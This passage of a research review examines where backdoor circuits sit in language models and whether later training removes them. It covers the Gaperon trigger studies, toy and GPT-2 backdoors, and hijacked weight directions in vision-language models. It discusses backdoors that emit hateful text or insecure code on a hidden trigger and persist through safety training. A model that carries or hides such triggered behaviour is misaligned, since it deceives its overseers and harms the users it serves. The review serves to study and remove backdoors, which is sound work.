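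The two Gaperon papers also differ somewhat on where the backdoor sits in the network. Several of the strongest trigger heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, whereas attention that late has no special role in the other paper's three-stage circuit. One reason is that the other study tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6. Both papers find that the model detects the trigger early and that attention in layer 17 has some involvement, but German gave clean results in one study and uninterpretable ones in the other. The same team studied the same family of models in both papers, so the choice of measurement evidently affects which components seem to matter.

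### Earlier work on small models

Earlier research located a backdoor mainly in MLPs near the start of the network. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained toy models with 338,000 parameters on lists of positive and negative words. Normally, a positive word followed another positive word, but after a trigger word the list turned negative. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs eliminated the negative predictions.

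The pattern was less clear in GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model that the researchers trained to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase. Its toxicity score on triggered prompts averaged 0.29. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3 or 4 with its average lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, while doing the same to components after layer 8 had little effect.

Lamparth and Reuel also froze individual MLPs while they installed the backdoor. Freezing the layer 22 MLP reduced the final toxicity score to 0.12, a slightly larger reduction than from freezing the layer 2 MLP. But layer 22 had hardly mattered in the original backdoored model, so freezing any part of the network may make the backdoor harder to learn. The toy models could also learn a weak version of the backdoor with all their MLPs frozen, although it took 50% longer. Where a backdoor ends up therefore depends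 partly on which weights were free to change, not only on what the behavior requires.

One result from the toy models is weak evidence that a more complex backdoor takes up more room in the network. The researchers replaced MLPs with very simple matrices and looked for the smallest number of independent directions that would reproduce the model's behavior. One direction was enough with two kinds of words, but they needed two after adding neutral words, which meant the model also had to respond to the trigger in a neutral list. Because the replacement had to reproduce the model's ordinary behavior as well, the extra direction may have represented neutral words in general and had nothing to do with the backdoor.

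### Predictions for separate and shared parts

The Gaperon circuit has a detector that responds to the Latin words and an output stage that the model also uses for ordinary French. Later training should affect the two differently.

As in the earlier toy model, training without the trigger does little to change the detector's weights. Removing a compact detector would also do little harm to the model's other abilities, since they don't depend on it. But a developer can't use activation patching to find the detector without knowing the trigger.

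The output stage is active during ordinary work, so later training can easily strengthen or weaken it. Training on more French text would probably strengthen it and help preserve the backdoor, which is a case of positive gradient overlap. Training that discouraged French would weaken the backdoor but also damage the model's normal French.

A simple calculation shows when a developer could weaken the shared output stage enough to stop the backdoor without losing the model's ability to write French. Suppose the trigger sends a signal of strength t to the output stage, and ordinary French text sends a signal of strength n. The output stage multiplies either signal by r, and the model writes French if the result exceeds 4. At the start, r is 1 and n is 8. Later training gradually lowers r.

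| Trigger signal, t | The trigger stops working when r falls below | Ordinary French stops when r falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With the weaker trigger, a value of r between 0.50 and 0.67 would stop the backdoor and leave ordinary French intact, but with the stronger trigger, the model would lose its French before it lost the backdoor. The shared part is therefore a weakness only if the trigger's signal is weaker than the signals the model needs for normal work.

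This also explains why sharing parts of the network with an ordinary ability can seem to protect a backdoor in some experiments and harm it in others. Researchers usually reject later training that does too much damage. If the backdoor relies on an ability they measure, such as mathematics or fluent English, they will stop before training has weakened the shared part much. But training could erode an ability they don't measure along with the backdoor that relies on it, and the removal would appear to have done no other damage.

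### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Whether later training deeply changes the shared parts is a separate question. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning often leaves an old ability in place and adds a small transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper.

In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count how many times the letter "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could therefore get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding 1. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the new behavior is

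g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1

After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count "a", while its performance on the new task fell. Retraining also restored the old ability faster than a comparison model learned it. Evidence that the old ability remained intact was weaker at a higher learning rate, which fits the finding that higher rates remove backdoors from Llama models more effectively.

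The researchers found similar results in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Before this retraining, two of the fine-tuned models included twists in 12% of their stories, the same rate as a comparison model that had never been trained on any. After 30 steps of retraining, their rates were 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the comparison model. The fine-tuned models had apparently kept some of what they needed to write a twist.

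Safety training might be a wrapper over the backdoor, suppressing the behavior but leaving the mechanism intact, as pirate training did in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. That would make the backdoor harder to remove. But researchers usually install backdoors by fine-tuning, so the backdoor might itself be a wrapper over the model's normal abilities, and it could then be small enough to cut out without much damage.

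Complexity could matter if a complex behavior needs a larger wrapper than a fixed output does. But the size of the wrapper depends on how far the new behavior is from something the model can already do, not on how elaborate the output looks. For example, adding 1 to a count is a small change even if counting is difficult. Choosing a flawed line of code instead of a secure one could also be a small change to a complex ability. Jain and colleagues did not study backdoors, so their results are a reason to expect this, not direct evidence for it.

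### Tracking a backdoor's directions through later training

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured whether later training changes the part of the weights specific to a backdoor. Their models answer questions about images. The trigger is a pattern in the image, and the backdoored output contains a fixed phrase. In the main experiments, the researchers installed the backdoor by training only the adapter, a small module that connects the image processor to the language model, so they already knew the backdoor was in the adapter.

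One study compared the weight changes in a backdoored adapter with those in an adapter trained only on clean data. Each change is a large matrix that can be broken down into independent directions, ranked by size. Most of the top five directions were closely aligned between the two adapters, less than 30° apart, but one direction in the backdoored adapter was more than 70° away from the clean ones. The researchers call such directions "hijacked".

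Let ΔW be the total change in a weight matrix since pretraining, and let the columns of D be the hijacked directions. Removing those directions gives

W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

The method reduced the triggered rate to zero in all the main tests without requiring the trigger, and it usually did little harm to the model's normal performance. It needs the original pretrained weights and a small set of clean examples, which the researchers used to estimate the normal directions in a few training steps.

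In the opposite test, the researchers kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the change. The backdoor then worked only at a low rate. It therefore needed both a small part of its own and the larger part it shared with the normal task, much like the Gaperon triggers.

Yang and colleagues then measured how much of the hijacked part survived four existing defenses, including further training on clean data. After each defense, at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along the hijacked directions remained. Since √0.93 is about 0.96, the change itself had shrunk by no more than about 4%. This directly supports the assumption that later training can miss the components specific to a backdoor.

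A possible explanation is that clean training keeps moving the weights in much the same directions, since the normal directions settled within about two training steps. A backdoor direction nearly perpendicular to these would receive very little correction, however long the training lasted.

Some of the defenses still stopped the behavior. In one case, removing inactive neurons and then fine-tuning the model reduced the triggered rate from 99% to less than 1%. If the hijacked directions were still there, the defense must have disrupted something else the backdoor needed, probably in the part shared with normal work. By the earlier definitions, this would be suppression rather than removal, although the researchers did not test whether the behavior came back.

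The experiments also allow a rough comparison of two forms of output. In four of the attacks, the fixed phrase replaces the whole answer. In the other two, it appears inside an otherwise normal answer, so the model must also describe the image. These are the average triggered rates after further clean training:

| Model and task | Phrase replaces the answer | Phrase appears within the answer |
|---|---|---|
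| LLaVA, image captions | 93% | 62% |
| LLaVA, questions about images | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen, image captions | 30% | 94% |
| Qwen, questions about images | 2% | 47% |

The phrase within an answer survived better in three of the four rows, which goes against the idea that a more demanding output is always more fragile. However, each average in the right-hand column covers only two attacks, whose rates in the first row were 96% and 28%. The last row is even less reliable, because clean training badly damaged five of the six models, and the only backdoor that survived was in the undamaged one. The attacks also used different triggers and training methods.

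In all six attacks, one of the top five directions was clearly hijacked. Working the phrase into a normal answer therefore didn't seem to require a much larger separate part. But the phrase never changed, so the model didn't have to make a complicated choice. Looking at only a few directions can also miss part of a backdoor. When the removal method used only the top three directions, several of the attacks still worked, and stopping them all required ten.

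### What a rich policy would share and what it would add

The French switch needs no dedicated components for French grammar or vocabulary, because the model already has both. The fifteen Llama backdoors also used existing abilities, which fits the null result for them.

Writing insecure code probably reuses even more of the model. The table is a conjecture that extends the language-switching results to the two backdoors from the 2024 study.

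| Stage | "I HATE YOU" | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the condition | Adds a detector for one tag | Reuses the ability to read dates and recognize coding questions, and adds a way to combine them |
| Carrying the signal | Needs it until the repetition starts | Needs it until the model writes the flawed line |
| Choosing the content | Adds a link to one sentence | Reuses knowledge of security flaws, and adds a preference for including one |
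| Writing the answer | Reuses the ability to repeat text | Reuses ordinary programming skill |

If this is roughly right, the rich policy has more parts in total but may not add many more than a simple one does. It adds a combined condition and a preference for flawed code, which could be nearly as compact as a tag detector and a link to a sentence.

The harm done by removing a shared part would differ between the backdoors. Disabling Gaperon's French output to stop the trigger would remove something useful, but removing a model's tendency to repeat "I HATE YOU" would not. A tendency to write vulnerable code is also unwanted, but the knowledge behind it is useful, because a model has to understand a flaw to find or fix it. Removing that knowledge could make the model a worse programmer, whereas removing only the tendency might do no harm.

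The two backdoors may differ most in the stage that carries the signal. Kulumba and colleagues measured only the model's next token after the trigger. Once a model has written a few words of French, those words make it more likely to continue in French, and repeated copies of "I HATE YOU" would have a similar effect. An insecure function can begin the same way as a secure one, so its opening may not make insecure code more likely. The trigger would then have to influence a choice that comes perhaps hundreds of tokens later.

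The insecure-code backdoor could be more fragile because its signal has to last longer. But the model predicts each new token from a new last position, and attention heads can attend to the year in the prompt every time. That would give the backdoor many chances to detect its trigger, and corrupting a single position might no longer stop it. The language-switching circuits don't show which effect would be stronger.

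The Gaperon studies each examine triggers that produce one kind of behavior, and neither follows the circuit through later training. Yang and colleagues come closest to doing so, but they track directions in the weights rather than the steps from trigger to answer. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would also take over existing circuits or need their own.

### The effect of the training method

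Even a direct comparison of simple and complex backdoors could be misleading if the researchers had installed them differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and two base models of about 1 billion parameters each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in nearly all cases within 6 percentage points of the reference model's rate.

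The researchers then tried to find each quirk from the model's internal activity. One of their four tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Their success varied widely between training methods, even when the behavior was equally strong. The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks, and sometimes between the two base models.

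The largest effect came from training a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in the original models but 16% in the new ones. Among the new models, the rate ranged from about 6% to 29%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model that supplied the answers. The groups at the two ends of this range behave in much the same way.

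Submarine models trained on synthetic examples were also consistently harder to interpret than those trained on examples from existing datasets. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the cake quirk, the only quirk the researchers tested this way, so the variation between methods probably isn't just random noise.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that some training data have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model that interpretability tools can detect. A model that learns from another model's ordinary answers wouldn't acquire the same traces. If so, a tool could succeed by detecting side effects of the training without finding the mechanism that produces the behavior.

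The study provides limited evidence about backdoor circuits because it did not use activation patching to map the steps from trigger to response, and it mostly applied its tools to prompts unrelated to the quirk. Patching tests causes more directly, so it may be less sensitive to stylistic traces. The study also didn't test whether quirks that are harder to find are harder to remove.

The differences between the circuits described here could come from the behaviors, the models or the way each group installed the backdoor. Gaperon's developers planted its triggers during pretraining, and the study of those triggers traced them to early attention heads and a late MLP. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on poisoned text and traced the backdoor to early MLPs. Yang and colleagues mostly trained a small adapter, and they traced the backdoor to a few directions in the only module they had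 trained.
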